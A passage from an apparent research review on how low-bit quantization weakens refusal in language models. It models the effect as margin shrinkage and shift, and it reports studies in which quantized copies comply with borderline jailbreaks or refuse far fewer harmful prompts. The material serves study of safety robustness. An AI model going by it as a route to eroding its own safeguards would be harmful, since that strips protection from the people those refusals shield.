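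margin *m* = ln(probability of a refusing token / probability of any other token)

A positive margin means refusal is more likely than not. If there are only two plausible openings and the model always takes the more likely one, the reply changes when the margin crosses zero. A prompt with a 98% refusal probability has a margin of 3.89, and one with a 57% probability has a margin of 0.28. An error of −0.3 in the margin would change the reply to the second prompt but hardly affect the first.

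Rounding could change these margins in more than one way. It could add noise, so that some rise and others fall. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* and, in Kaya's summary, found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and does so more for some kinds of decision than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the shrinkage they propose as roughly linear. Such a rule has the form

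new margin *m′* = *c* × *m* + *b*

where *c* is below 1 and *b* is a shift that applies to every prompt. The next table uses illustrative values, with *c* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.3.

| Refusal probability in the original | Margin | After shrinking | After shrinking and shifting | New refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.89 | 3.11 | 2.81 | 94% |
| 57% | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.07 | 48% |
| 43% | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.53 | 37% |

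Shrinking alone never reverses a decision, since a positive number multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. Shrinking matters more when the model samples its replies. On the 98% prompt, it would by itself raise the chance of a non-refusing opening from 2% to about 4%. The shift reverses the weak refusal, and a positive shift would turn some compliant replies into refusals. Noise would cause changes in both directions, and if the prompts lay evenly on either side of zero, these changes would cancel, as they did in Kaya's 4-bit Llama with forced openings.

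In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, Razan and Shivam (2026) tested whether rounding affects refusals the way random noise does. According to Kaya, they compared real 4-bit rounding with random weight noise and found that the original model's weakest refusals were the ones that reversed. The noise model predicted fewer reversals than real rounding caused, so real rounding errors seem to affect first-token margins in a way that random errors don't.

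*The Vulnerability Window* found a similar pattern in other decisions. In reward models, 88.9% to 100% of reversals occurred where the original margin was less than twice the typical quantization noise, whichever quantizer was used. But when Qwen2.5-3B acted as a judge, some of its decisions reversed at margins three to five times the noise, which random errors should almost never cause.

Margins help explain why a build can change its answers to borderline jailbreaks and still refuse a blunt request for a bomb recipe. They explain Kadadekar's largest losses less easily. By the judge's count, the original Llama-3.2-1B refused every harmful prompt, while its GPTQ copy refused 55.7%. If the original had around a 98% chance of refusing most of those prompts, rounding would have had to lower the margins by nearly 4, far more than the changes in the table. Badly damaged weights or a missing chat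 template could cause a drop that large. Measuring the original's margins on those 220 prompts would show how far they had to fall.

### Compensation, scaling and protected tensors

No study compared here has shown a mechanism by which GPTQ's error compensation, AWQ's activation scaling or the extra bits in Q4_K_M preserve or damage refusal. The margin account predicts which prompts are vulnerable, but it gives no reason to prefer a method unless that method changes the margins less or in a different direction.

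GPTQ could change how often a model refuses if its error compensation moves error onto harmful requests. Testing this would require comparing first-token margins on harmful prompts between copies of the model quantized with and without compensation. Kadadekar's cosines can't settle the question, because they would stay high even if the margins fell.

AWQ would protect refusal if the channels with the largest average inputs also carried the refusal signal. Nobody has measured that overlap. Kadadekar's neuron test comes closest, but it combines AWQ with GPTQ and found more error in the safety-associated neurons.

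The protected-tensor explanation has the most support from the model's structure. Arditi and colleagues list the matrices that write to the residual stream, and therefore along the refusal direction: the embeddings, the attention output matrices and the feed-forward down-projections. Q4_K_M's extra bits in the down-projections should make their contribution more accurate, but the same bits didn't prevent the shift in Kaya's mixed build of Qwen2.5-3B. The shared embedding matrix, which only Q4_K_M stores in 6 bits, is still a possible cause. It writes to the residual stream and also turns the stream's final state into token probabilities, so its extra precision could affect the first-token margin in both roles, but none of these studies has tested it separately.
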